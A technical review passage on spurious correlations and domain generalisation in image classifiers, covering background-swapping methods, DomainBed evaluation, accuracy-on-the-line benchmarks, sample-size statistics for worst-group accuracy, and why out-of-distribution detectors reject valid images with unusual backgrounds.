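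Feng and colleagues swap backgrounds between pictures without generating images. A pretrained network divides each picture into seven regions and describes each region by a list of numbers. A vision-language model then ranks the regions by relevance to the task. During training, the method keeps the top region, replaces the other six with regions of the same rank from another picture, and leaves the label unchanged. Average worst-group accuracy over four datasets rose from 47.8% to 65.3% without group or domain labels, and to 72.7% in combination with IRM. Random rankings gave much worse results. On a dataset of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the class and gender is the spurious feature, the method scored 60.9% against 84.1% for DFR, perhaps because both features appear in the same part of the picture.

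The main limit of background replacement is that it works only when the spurious feature lies outside the object. In a chest X-ray, a pacemaker lies over the anatomy that the classifier has to examine. Zech and colleagues' classifier could identify the hospital from most regions of the image, so there is no separate background to replace. Editing the image can help with text markers at the edge of an X-ray, but probably not with differences between machines.

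### Keeping the object and its context apart

Random backgrounds also teach a classifier to ignore useful context. Janouskova and colleagues object to this, citing an earlier ImageNet experiment in which a classifier given only backgrounds was right on nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. Their method, RCOR, makes one prediction from the whole image and another from a crop of the object, then chooses between them.

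A general-purpose detector proposes several crops and gives each an "objectness" score w, which measures how much it looks like a complete object. For each crop, RCOR multiplies w by the classifier's confidence p and keeps the crop with the highest product. It uses the crop's answer if

w × p > w₁ × p_full,

where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the picture and p_full is the confidence for the whole picture. Otherwise it uses the answer from the whole picture. In the earlier example of the apple, CLIP was more confident about the crop, so RCOR answers "apple" if the crop also has the highest objectness. In the example of the car, confidence was only 46% for the crop and 80% for the whole picture, so RCOR answers "car".

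Janouskova and colleagues report that RCOR keeps most of the crop's advantage on unusual backgrounds while restoring accuracy on ordinary ones. It needs no group labels and can work with an existing classifier. But it relies on the more confident answer being more likely to be right. A classifier that has learned a strong background rule may give a wrong answer for the whole picture with high confidence, and RCOR would then select that answer.

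### What pretraining on broad data adds

Pretraining gives a network features for many objects before the developer's own data can bias it towards a background. All the Waterbirds experiments above start from a network trained on ImageNet or a larger collection, so their scores already include this benefit. Pretraining is probably much of the reason small balanced sets are enough.

Pretrained features alone don't solve the problem. Feng and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a frozen pretrained network and obtained an average worst-group accuracy of 54.1% over their four datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network raised this to 59.8%, still below the 65.3% from exchanging regions. The final classifier learns how to weight the features from the developer's data, so biased data produce biased weights however good the features are. Vision-language models that classify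 images without further training avoid this step, but they still rely on backgrounds to some extent, as the previous section described.

### Failure without a spurious correlation

The last row of Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds results suggests that a classifier can fail even when the background was not correlated with the label in training, although every method so far assumes that such a correlation causes the failure. One network's Waterbirds training data contained only birds on grey, so there was no correlation between landscape and class. It scored 95.5% on birds against grey but only 75.2% on the worst group when the birds had landscapes behind them, about the same as the network trained on strongly correlated backgrounds. One likely explanation is that the pretrained features respond to landscapes and that training on grey images did not lead the last layer to give those responses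 no weight. The network trained on balanced landscapes scored 91.9%, so training on varied backgrounds that carry no information about the class seems to help.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe a related mechanism in *Feature Contamination* (2024). In their analysis of small networks, a unit that detects a core feature of one class is active mainly on images of that class. Training therefore also makes the unit more sensitive to whatever else those images contain, including their backgrounds, even if the same backgrounds are equally common in the other class. The unit's response then changes when the backgrounds change. They also found that training a network to reproduce the features of one that generalised well was not enough to make it generalise too.

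Balancing the groups removes a correlation but not this effect. A developer who has balanced the data and still sees a drop in new domains may need more varied backgrounds, or a method that explicitly makes features match across backgrounds, as in the first stage of Yadav and colleagues' training.

### Choosing a method

Last-layer retraining is a sensible first choice for a developer who suspects a particular spurious feature and has a few hundred labelled images. It takes little compute and performs well in recent comparisons, and a poor result suggests that the network has not learned the core feature well enough. The table below gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds unless otherwise noted, along with the ERM score from the same comparison where available.

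| Method | Information needed | Typical gain over ERM | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsetting | Group labels on training images | 74.9% to 89.1% | Discards most of the data |
| Upsampling or upweighting | Group labels on training images | 63.7% to 88.0% | Fixed weights suit some groups badly |
| Group DRO | Group labels on training and validation images | 63.7% to 91.4% | Memorises small groups unless regularisation is strong |
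| Deep Feature Reweighting | Group labels on a small held-out set | 74.9% to 92.9% | Leaves the background in the features |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels on validation images | 74.9% to 86.7% | Misses the minority group if the first network trains too long |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Domain labels, from enough varied domains | 17.1% to 66.9% in the test domain of Colored MNIST | Accepts classifiers that still use the spurious feature |
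| Feature alignment | Domain labels | About none on the hard version of Spawrious | Removes useful information when class frequencies differ |
| Generated backgrounds with Group DRO | A way to cut out the object, plus group labels | 70.8% to 92.5% | Cannot remove spurious features on the object itself |
| Exchanging ranked regions | A vision-language model and a description of the task | 47.8% to 65.3%, average of four datasets | Weak when core and spurious features share a region |
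| Separate object and context predictions | An object detector | Better accuracy on unusual backgrounds | Follows a confident but wrong answer from the background |

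## Testing on domains the classifier has not seen

Most of the gains in the previous section come from datasets whose designers chose which correlation would change. A developer about to release a classifier at a new hospital does not know what will change there. The closest available substitute is to train on data from some hospitals and measure accuracy at others.

### Holding out whole domains

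Suppose a developer has labelled X-rays from eight hospitals. A sound test would go roughly like this:

1. Set two hospitals aside before anyone looks at their images. If a patient visited one of them and also a training hospital, keep all of that patient's images on one side.
2. Use the other six hospitals to train, and to choose between methods and settings by a rule written down in advance.
3. Freeze the classifier and run it once on the two test hospitals.
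4. Report accuracy for each test hospital and for each group within it, with an interval, next to the accuracy of an ERM classifier that received the same care.

Researchers with few domains usually use each domain once as the test domain and train a separate classifier on the rest. This makes better use of the data, but it evaluates the training procedure rather than a single classifier, since each classifier is tested on only one domain.

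An average over domains can hide poor accuracy in one of them. Terra Incognita, a benchmark built from the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues, uses four camera locations. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists the accuracy of ERM at each location when the other three supply the training data: 56.9%, 49.8%, 42.1% and 35.7%. The average is 46.1%, about ten points above the accuracy at the worst location. The gap is larger on Colored MNIST, the digit task in which colour is the spurious feature. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods keep high accuracy in the two domains where colour mostly agrees with the label and do poorly in the one where it mostly disagrees. For example, accuracies of 72%, 73% and 10% would average 52%, which is not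 close to the accuracy in any of the three domains.

### Choosing the settings

Every training method has settings that the developer must choose, such as the penalty weight λ in invariant risk minimisation (IRM) or the size of the training steps. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for choosing them:

- Training-domain validation holds back part of each training domain and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on those parts combined.
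- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, measures accuracy on it, repeats this for each training domain and picks the settings with the highest average. The developer then retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because a developer would not have those labels.

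Colored MNIST shows why the model-selection rule matters, because colour predicts the label better than shape in the training domains but is misleading in the test domain. IRM with a small λ produces a classifier that relies on colour and is right on 85% of the validation images, while a large enough λ produces one that relies on shape and is right on 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects the small λ, which reduces IRM to ordinary ERM. Leave-one-domain-out validation has the same problem, because a colour rule learned in either training domain still works in the other. Only oracle selection, which uses validation data from the test domain, selects the shape classifier.

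The measured scores fit this account. The table gives accuracy averaged over the test domains, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments:

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, IRM | Terra Incognita, ERM | Terra Incognita, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 51.5% | 52.0% | 46.1% | 43.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 36.7% | 40.3% | 41.4% | 44.9% |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 57.8% | 67.7% | 53.0% | 52.4% |

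How two methods compare can depend on the rule used to select models. IRM's lead over ERM on Colored MNIST is half a point under one rule and ten points under another. On Terra Incognita, ERM beats Group DRO under training-domain validation but loses to it under leave-one-domain-out validation. Some of that reversal may be due to chance, since these scores have standard errors of one to two points.

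The oracle row also shows how much a developer can gain by choosing settings on the test domain. Choosing among only 20 settings this way raised ERM's score on Terra Incognita by 6.9 points, while no method beat ERM there by more than 2.5 points under training-domain validation. A researcher who tunes a new method on the test domain but takes the ERM score from an older paper could therefore report a large improvement where there is none.

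### DomainBed

The table comes from DomainBed, a software package and set of experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. They built it because published comparisons used different networks, data splits and selection rules. The final version covers fourteen algorithms, including ERM, Group DRO, IRM and the feature-alignment methods, on seven image datasets. Each domain serves in turn as the test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 networks in all. Except on the two datasets of digits, every algorithm started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 and used the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

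Under training-domain validation, ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy over the seven datasets, and CORAL, the best algorithm, averaged 67.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point, although in their own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0% against 63.2%). They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM anywhere, and they recommend using ERM or CORAL.

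The size of the network mattered more than the algorithm. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised the average accuracy of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) from 62.8% to 66.6%. Some earlier papers had used the smaller network, so their ERM scores were too low to serve as a baseline for methods tested on the larger one.

Averages over seven datasets can also be unstable. The first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper compared nine algorithms, and MMD had the highest average under leave-one-domain-out validation, at 64.7%. In the final version, MMD averaged 60.7%, the second lowest of fourteen algorithms. More than half of the drop came from one dataset.

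Although ERM loses to several of these methods by 15 points or more on Waterbirds, it can match them on DomainBed, partly because many of them include ERM as a special case, as IRM does when λ is zero, and a selection rule can pick that case. The kind of shift probably matters more. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction between diversity shift, in which test inputs come from a region that training did not cover, and correlation shift, in which a spurious correlation changes or reverses. In every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look (photographs in one domain, cartoons in another) but is probably a weak predictor of the labels, so a method that removes spurious correlations has little to remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that group-aware methods are better suited to datasets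 such as Waterbirds, where the spurious signal is simple and shifts strongly, than to the subtle, many-sided shifts in DomainBed.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that a claim that nothing beats ERM can only hold for a particular set of datasets and networks. They doubt that their own datasets are the right ones, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons to train on.

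### Re-evaluations since 2025

Later studies mostly agree with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites work in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of ERM, outperformed all recent specialised methods on the DomainBed datasets. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared ERM with alternative training objectives on motion-sensor data. In one of its two settings, no alternative significantly beat ERM and several were significantly worse. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that could be due to chance. In the other setting, no objective differed significantly from ERM overall.

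*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) held out whole datasets to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. Seven domain-generalisation strategies changed accuracy on the held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing an 8.4-point gap. The paper attributes this to overlap inside the network between the signals for "malicious" and "comes from this dataset", which means that removing one damages the other. The tuning was not exhaustive, so a better setting may exist.

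Re-running a published method can shrink its advantage dramatically. *Common Principal Component Networks* gives both published and reproduced scores on Terra Incognita for IB-ERM, a variant that also limits how much information the features carry:

| Terra Incognita | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| IB-ERM | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| Difference | 10.3 points | 1.3 points |

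Some researchers now avoid using test-domain data to select a model. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), for instance, chooses which saved network to evaluate without using that data. It also runs empirical risk minimisation (ERM) under its own protocol instead of importing scores from other work.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* considers domains in which the same input can call for different labels, as when two hospitals use different cutoffs for an enlarged heart. In this setting, a classifier that uses knowledge of which domain an input comes from can provably do strictly better than one trained by running ERM on the pooled data. This does not help at a hospital the developer knows nothing about.

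### Tissue slides and reader comments

WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice, including medical images, satellite images and text. In its Camelyon17 dataset, a classifier decides whether a small piece of a microscope slide contains tumour tissue, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training slides.

Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. Classifiers built on one of these networks had plotted accuracies of 70% to 100% at the training hospitals and about 45% to 70% at the new hospital. Classifiers built on another network had similar accuracy at the training hospitals but about 65% to 90% at the new one. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues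 described, so testing requires several training runs as well as a new hospital.

CivilComments contains about two million comments from readers of news sites, and the classifier has to recognise toxic ones. The groups within the dataset combine the label with whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion or a gender, and accuracy varies a great deal between them. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reports that an ERM classifier's accuracies on these groups had a standard deviation of 19.4 points. The best method in that comparison reached 72.5% on its worst group. If a new site's readers discussed religion more often, overall accuracy could fall without any change in how people write.

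### Accuracy on the line

Drops like these might matter less if developers could predict them. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many models' accuracy on the new distribution against their accuracy on the old one. On many datasets, the points fell close to a rising straight line after a standard transformation stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. This held for variants of two common image collections, satellite images and camera-trap images of wildlife, and across different architectures, settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17.

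If the line held everywhere, developers could choose between classifiers by their ordinary test scores and would need to test on new domains only to measure the size of the drop. It does not hold in the two-clue example, where the background rule scores higher in training and much lower afterwards.

Teney and colleagues found such reversals in real data. On Camelyon17, they retrained the last layer of each of the ten networks many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For most of the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one. They also trained batches of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other, which produced a wider variety of classifiers and made the reversal obvious. They tested five more datasets and found reversals in four, including Waterbirds and a task of sorting scientific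 abstracts from different years into 172 subjects.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these reversals, in which a lower score on old data goes with better results elsewhere, because of the models they chose. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the downward trends vanished and the points formed a vertical band, as an earlier study had reported. A researcher who keeps only the models with the best score on old data discards the evidence that a lower score might go with better results elsewhere. This criticism applies to training-domain validation in general, including its use in DomainBed. Teney and colleagues admit that they cannot say how common reversals are. Finding a better classifier in a plot also doesn't show that the developer could have identified it without labels from the new hospital.

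### Why a rising line can disqualify a benchmark

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw a stronger conclusion. In their view, a benchmark that shows the line is unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious features at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. Such a benchmark should give a classifier that ignores the spurious feature a higher score than an otherwise similar one that uses it.
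2. This can happen only if the correlation between the feature and the label reverses, or weakens enough, in the test domain.
3. If it does, greater reliance on the feature raises accuracy on old data and lowers it on new data, so models should not form a strong rising line.
4. A benchmark on which they do form one therefore lacks the necessary change, and cannot show the benefit of ignoring the feature.

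The two-clue example makes "enough" precise. Let a classifier follow the background on a share u of images and the bird's shape on the others. The shape is right 90% of the time everywhere. The background is right 95% of the time in training and a share b of the time in the new domain. Then

old accuracy = 0.90 + 0.05u
new accuracy = 0.90 − (0.90 − b)u.

If b is 10%, the classifier loses 16 points of accuracy on new data for each point it gains on old data by relying more on the background. If b is 92%, the correlation is weaker than in the old data, but the classifier still gains 0.4 points on new data for each such point, so the benchmark would rank the background rule first. Relying more on the background stops helping on new data when b falls to 90%, where the background is only as reliable as the shape.

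If every correlation in the training data helps on the usual benchmarks, a method that ignores one can only score lower, which would explain much of the success of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that many of the DomainBed and WILDS image datasets the researchers checked show "accuracy on the line", where models that do better on the training domains also do better on unseen ones. As an example of what such benchmarks miss, it describes a classifier for collapsed lungs that had learned to look for the chest tube, which doctors insert only after the diagnosis.

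Step 4 seems to me the weakest, because models can differ in ways other than their reliance on the spurious feature.

Suppose every model follows the background on 20% of images and they differ only in how well they read shapes. In a new domain where b is 10%, each model loses 17 points, but the models that read shapes better are still more accurate in both domains. Plotting accuracy in one domain against accuracy in the other therefore gives a perfect rising line. Such a line is good evidence against a benchmark only if the models vary in how much they use the spurious feature. Teney and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier studies. The plot in this example would still show the harm, because the line would lie 17 points below the line of equal accuracy.

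A positive correlation between models' accuracy on old data and their accuracy on new data can hide failures in part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, 2025) searched standard test sets and found coherent subsets, some containing more than half of the test set, on which models with higher accuracy on old data did worse. Because the method searches for these reversals, the results show that they exist but are weaker evidence of how often a user would meet one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

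If accuracy at several held-out hospitals rises with accuracy on the original test data, that trend suggests ordinary improvements will carry over to those hospitals, but it is poor evidence about a hospital where the spurious correlation reverses. The contrastive tests described earlier, such as adding a pacemaker to an image, are a better guide to performance there.

### Benchmarks that disagree

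Even benchmarks designed around spurious features can rank methods differently. Bell and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method, was best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. Across methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

They propose three checks. A benchmark should make ERM fail on some groups, it should give different methods different scores, and it should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty. To measure that difficulty they train one network by ERM and another with extra weight on small groups, then compute

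K = ln(likelihood of the worst group's correct labels under the reweighted network / their likelihood under the ERM network).

A high K means discouraging the spurious feature helps a lot, while a K near or below zero means the worst group is hard for some other reason. The table shows some of the results. Both spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and agreement measures how strongly a benchmark's results agree with those of others with similar K.

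| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, ERM | Spread between methods | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG (nine-class photographs) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG, which consists of Xiao and colleagues' unedited photographs, fails all three checks, and MultiNLI fails the agreement check. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so its worst groups seem to be hard for reasons that DFR does not address. That may explain the reversal, but the version of the task also matters. Yadav and colleagues reported 87.3% for DFR on NICO++, while the best score in Bell and colleagues' table is 37.8%, so the two almost certainly used different groups or settings.

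They advise computing K on one's own data and following the benchmark with the closest value. This requires group labels, and a developer who has those can also try the leading methods directly on that data. K is most useful for deciding whether a spurious feature is the main problem.

### Domains that pretraining has already covered

Holding out a domain is a poor test of generalisation if the pretrained network has already learned from that domain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues studied this problem in CLIP, the vision-language model from the earlier apple example (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). CLIP does well on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects, and researchers had often taken this as a sign that it generalises to unseen styles.

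Earlier work had removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. But a training set without copies of the test sketches can still contain millions of other sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches. At a strict threshold, it identified at least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION as renditions, or about 16 million images, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The set from which earlier researchers had removed near-copies was still at least 6.4% renditions.

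Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 57 million natural images only. These models did noticeably worse on renditions, and they conclude that examples from the test domain in CLIP's training data explain a significant part of its apparent generalisation. In some of the test sets, at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain.

A classifier's pretraining data may include images from the test domain, and whether this is a problem depends on what the test score is used to claim. If users will submit sketches, a network pretrained on millions of sketches is a sensible choice, and its score on sketches is a fair forecast of its performance. The same score would be a misleading forecast for a domain that is rare on the web, such as images from a new type of scanner. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends pretraining without labels or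 training from scratch, and using several test domains, which makes comparisons of algorithms cleaner. A developer who intends to release a pretrained classifier should test that classifier, preferably on images that were collected after its pretraining data and never published.

### How many images a claim needs

Worst-group accuracy often rests on few images. If a classifier is right on a share p of n independent images, the standard error of its accuracy is

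√(p(1 − p)/n).

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. An accuracy of 80% on 133 images has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/133), or about 3.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 87%. Two methods whose scores on this group differ by three points may well be equally good.

Suppose the requirement sets a floor of 75%. The interval from 133 images includes values below the floor, so an 80% score does not establish that the classifier meets it. For the lower end to reach 75%, the half-width must shrink to 5 points:

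n = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 246 images.

A developer who needs only a lower limit with 95% confidence, as in the X-ray specification, can replace 1.96 with 1.645 and needs 174 images. Both numbers assume the observed accuracy is 80%. A classifier whose true accuracy is 80% will score below that about half the time and fail. For an 80% chance of passing with the two-sided interval, the developer needs about 500 images. If the true accuracy is only 77%, the number rises to about 3,500.

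The formula is unreliable for very small groups and for accuracies near 100%. With 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, whereas an exact calculation gives a lower limit of 86% at 95% confidence.

Reporting the worst of many groups can make a classifier look worse than it is. If 20 groups of 133 images all had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest observed accuracy would still be about 73.5% on average. A low score in one group is therefore a reason to collect more images from it before concluding that the classifier fails there. Chance variation also makes it hard for a good classifier to pass in every group. If each of 20 groups independently has an 80% chance of passing, all of them pass only about 1% of the time. The developer would need around 1,150 images per group to raise that 1% to 80%.

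All these numbers depend on the images being independent. A camera trap may take ten pictures of the same animal in a few seconds, and a patient may have several X-rays. If the classifier's errors within each burst of ten have a correlation of 0.5, the 133 images carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. It is safer to count animals or patients, or to compute the interval by resampling whole bursts.

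Testing more images from the same hospital also cannot make up for testing at few hospitals. Suppose a classifier clearly meets its floor at five held-out hospitals, and future hospitals resemble a random draw from the same population. The developer can then say with 95% confidence only that the classifier would meet the floor at 55% or more of hospitals, because with a lower share, the probability of five successes in a row would be below 5%. Showing that it meets the floor at 95% of hospitals would take 59 successes in a row.

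## Why detectors reject valid inputs with unusual backgrounds

A classifier that does well at held-out hospitals is still of little use there if a detector rejects the images. Most detectors need no extra training because they compute their score from values the trained network already produces. Whether an unusual background leads to rejection depends largely on which of these values the detector uses.

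### Five common scores

A network turns an image into a list of features h, usually several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Its last layer combines these into one number per class, the logit z_k. Some detection scores use the logits and others use the features.

Maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its own answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

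p_k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j),

and the score is the largest p_k. The detector refuses when it is low.

The energy score is

ln(sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k),

and again a low value leads to refusal. It differs from softmax probability because it depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Logits of 10 and 5 give a softmax probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 3 and −2, but their energy scores are 10.0 and 3.0.

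Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from those of the nearest class:

D² = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are independent, D² is the sum of their squared deviations from the class average, each divided by that feature's variance. The detector rejects an input when its D² is high.

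The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new image's feature vector to that of its k-th closest training image, after every vector is scaled to length 1. The developer chooses k, and the score does not require class averages. The detector rejects the image if this distance is large.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the length r of whatever part of h lies outside them. It multiplies r by a constant α to obtain an extra "virtual" logit, and the score is the softmax probability of that logit:

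exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k).

The constant makes the average virtual logit on training images equal to their average largest logit. Suppose an image has class logits of 10 and 5 and a virtual logit of 10, which gives it a ViM score of about 50%. If an unusual background increases r by half but doesn't change the class logits, the virtual logit rises to 15 and the score to 99.3%. The detector will probably reject the image, although the classifier gives the same answer with the same confidence.

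### What the 95% threshold controls

For a score where high means familiar, the usual threshold t fixes

P(score ≥ t, given an ordinary input) = 0.95.

An unusual background can change the distribution of the scores, and the equation does not limit how many of those inputs the detector rejects. This is true even when the unusual backgrounds occur in the training data. In the Waterbirds training set, 240 of the 4,795 birds are on the unusual background for their class. A detector that rejected all 240 and nothing else would accept 95.0% of the training set, but only 10% of the birds in a new domain where 90% had such backgrounds.

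### A gull and a boat

A small example shows how a distance score can get both kinds of input wrong. Suppose a network describes each image by two independent, normally distributed features, shape and background, each with a variance of 1. Waterbirds have an average of 0 on both. Landbirds have an average shape of 6 and the same average background. For an image close to the waterbirds,

D² = shape² + background²,

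and 95% of ordinary waterbirds have a D² below 5.99. Now the system receives a gull with a perfectly typical shape in a bamboo forest, and a boat on a lake.

| Image | Shape | Background | D² | Decision at 5.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull in a bamboo forest | 0 | 4 | 16 | refuse |
| Boat on a lake | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | accept |

Both decisions are wrong. Suppose the classifier gives the background no weight and predicts "waterbird" whenever the shape value is below 3. It labels the gull correctly on any background, so the developer has trained it well by the standards of the earlier sections. The distance still counts the background because its formula doesn't account for which features the classifier uses.

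Loosening the threshold doesn't help much. The developer would have to raise it to 16 to accept the gull, and the detector would then accept 99.97% of ordinary waterbirds and any boat on a familiar lake whose shape is within four standard deviations of a bird's. Removing the background from the distance would reduce the gull's D² to 0, so the detector would accept it. But the boat's D² would stay at 2.25, below the one-feature threshold of 3.84, so the detector would still accept the boat. Rejecting the boat requires a feature that distinguishes boats from birds.

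In this example, a detector that thresholds softmax probability also accepts both images. The log-odds of "waterbird" are 18 − 6 × shape, which is 18 for the gull and 9 for the boat, so the confidence is above 99.9% in each case. A confidence score can be independent of the background if the classifier doesn't use it, but the two-clue classifier in the first section did, so its confidence depended on the background too.

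Real networks have many more features, which can make the problem worse. Suppose a network has 512 independent features with unit variance, and a new background shifts 500 of them by half a standard deviation each. The shifts add 125 to a D² that averages 512 on ordinary images. The 95% threshold is about 566, so the detector rejects about 97% of birds on the new background. An object that differs from a bird by three standard deviations in a single shape feature adds only 9 to D², so the detector rejects about 9% of such objects.

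The figure of 500 is invented, but networks do carry many features that a good classifier ignores. Le and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on Waterbirds gave zero weight to 65% of the features. A Mahalanobis detector on the same network would still include them all in its distance. The distance also grows when training backgrounds vary little, as they do at a fixed camera, because the detector divides by the variance. Halving a background feature's standard deviation quadruples what a given change adds to D².

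### New classes without a new style

To test whether real detectors behave this way, researchers need images that differ from the training data in only one respect. Many test sets of new classes come from different sources than the training images, so a detector can reject an image for its style and appear to have recognised that the object is new.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a collection that avoids this as far as possible. They used classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet set and took new classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, whose images were gathered in the same way. They removed any class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class ice cream. They also removed all living things, because ImageNet's categories for these overlap inconsistently, and spent 20 hours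 choosing classes that a person could tell from the known ones by eye. After a final check for mislabelled pictures, they had 31,807 images from 637 classes.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. A detector should accept every image of a known class and reject every image of a new one. The table below shows the AUROC for this task, averaged over the networks. The first three columns use known classes in corrupted pictures, in renditions such as paintings and toys, and in sketches. The last column uses ordinary ImageNet pictures.

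| Detector | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 79.8% |
| Max-logit | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 79.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 64.8% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% | 79.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 59.3% |
| Max-cosine | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 80.7% |
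| ASH-B | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% | 79.5% |
| ReAct | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% | 63.4% |

(Max-logit uses the largest logit and max-cosine the largest cosine similarity between the features and a class's weights. ASH-B and ReAct alter the features before computing a score.)

Every detector scored below 50%, the level expected from guessing, on renditions and sketches. The nearest-neighbour detector scored 26.3%, so in about 74 of 100 random pairs it ranked an ordinary photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one. Softmax probability, the simplest score, reached 46.4%.

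When style is the same on both sides, none of the newer scores beats softmax probability by as much as one point (last column). On OpenImage-O, an earlier collection of new classes from a different source, ASH-B had beaten softmax probability by 5.5 points and ViM by 4.3. Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the scores disagreed most and found that ASH-B tended to reject pictures containing text, while ViM tended to reject pictures that looked like textures. Part of the earlier advantage therefore probably came from such properties.

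Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors reject sketches and paintings simply because these lie further from the training photographs than new objects do. They measured the distance from each image to its closest ImageNet picture, using a separate network trained on other data, and compared renditions with new objects at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still flagged the renditions more readily. For softmax probability, the difference was not statistically significant.

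### A zoomed ostrich and an untrained network

A detector's score can change greatly while the classifier's answer and confidence barely change. A ResNet-50 recognised a photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and softmax probability, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked it above 99% of the new-class images. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, and softmax probability ranked it above 95.3% of the new-class images. However, energy now ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. With ViM or ReAct, a threshold set to reject three-quarters of the new-class images would also reject the ostrich. One picture can't show how often this happens.

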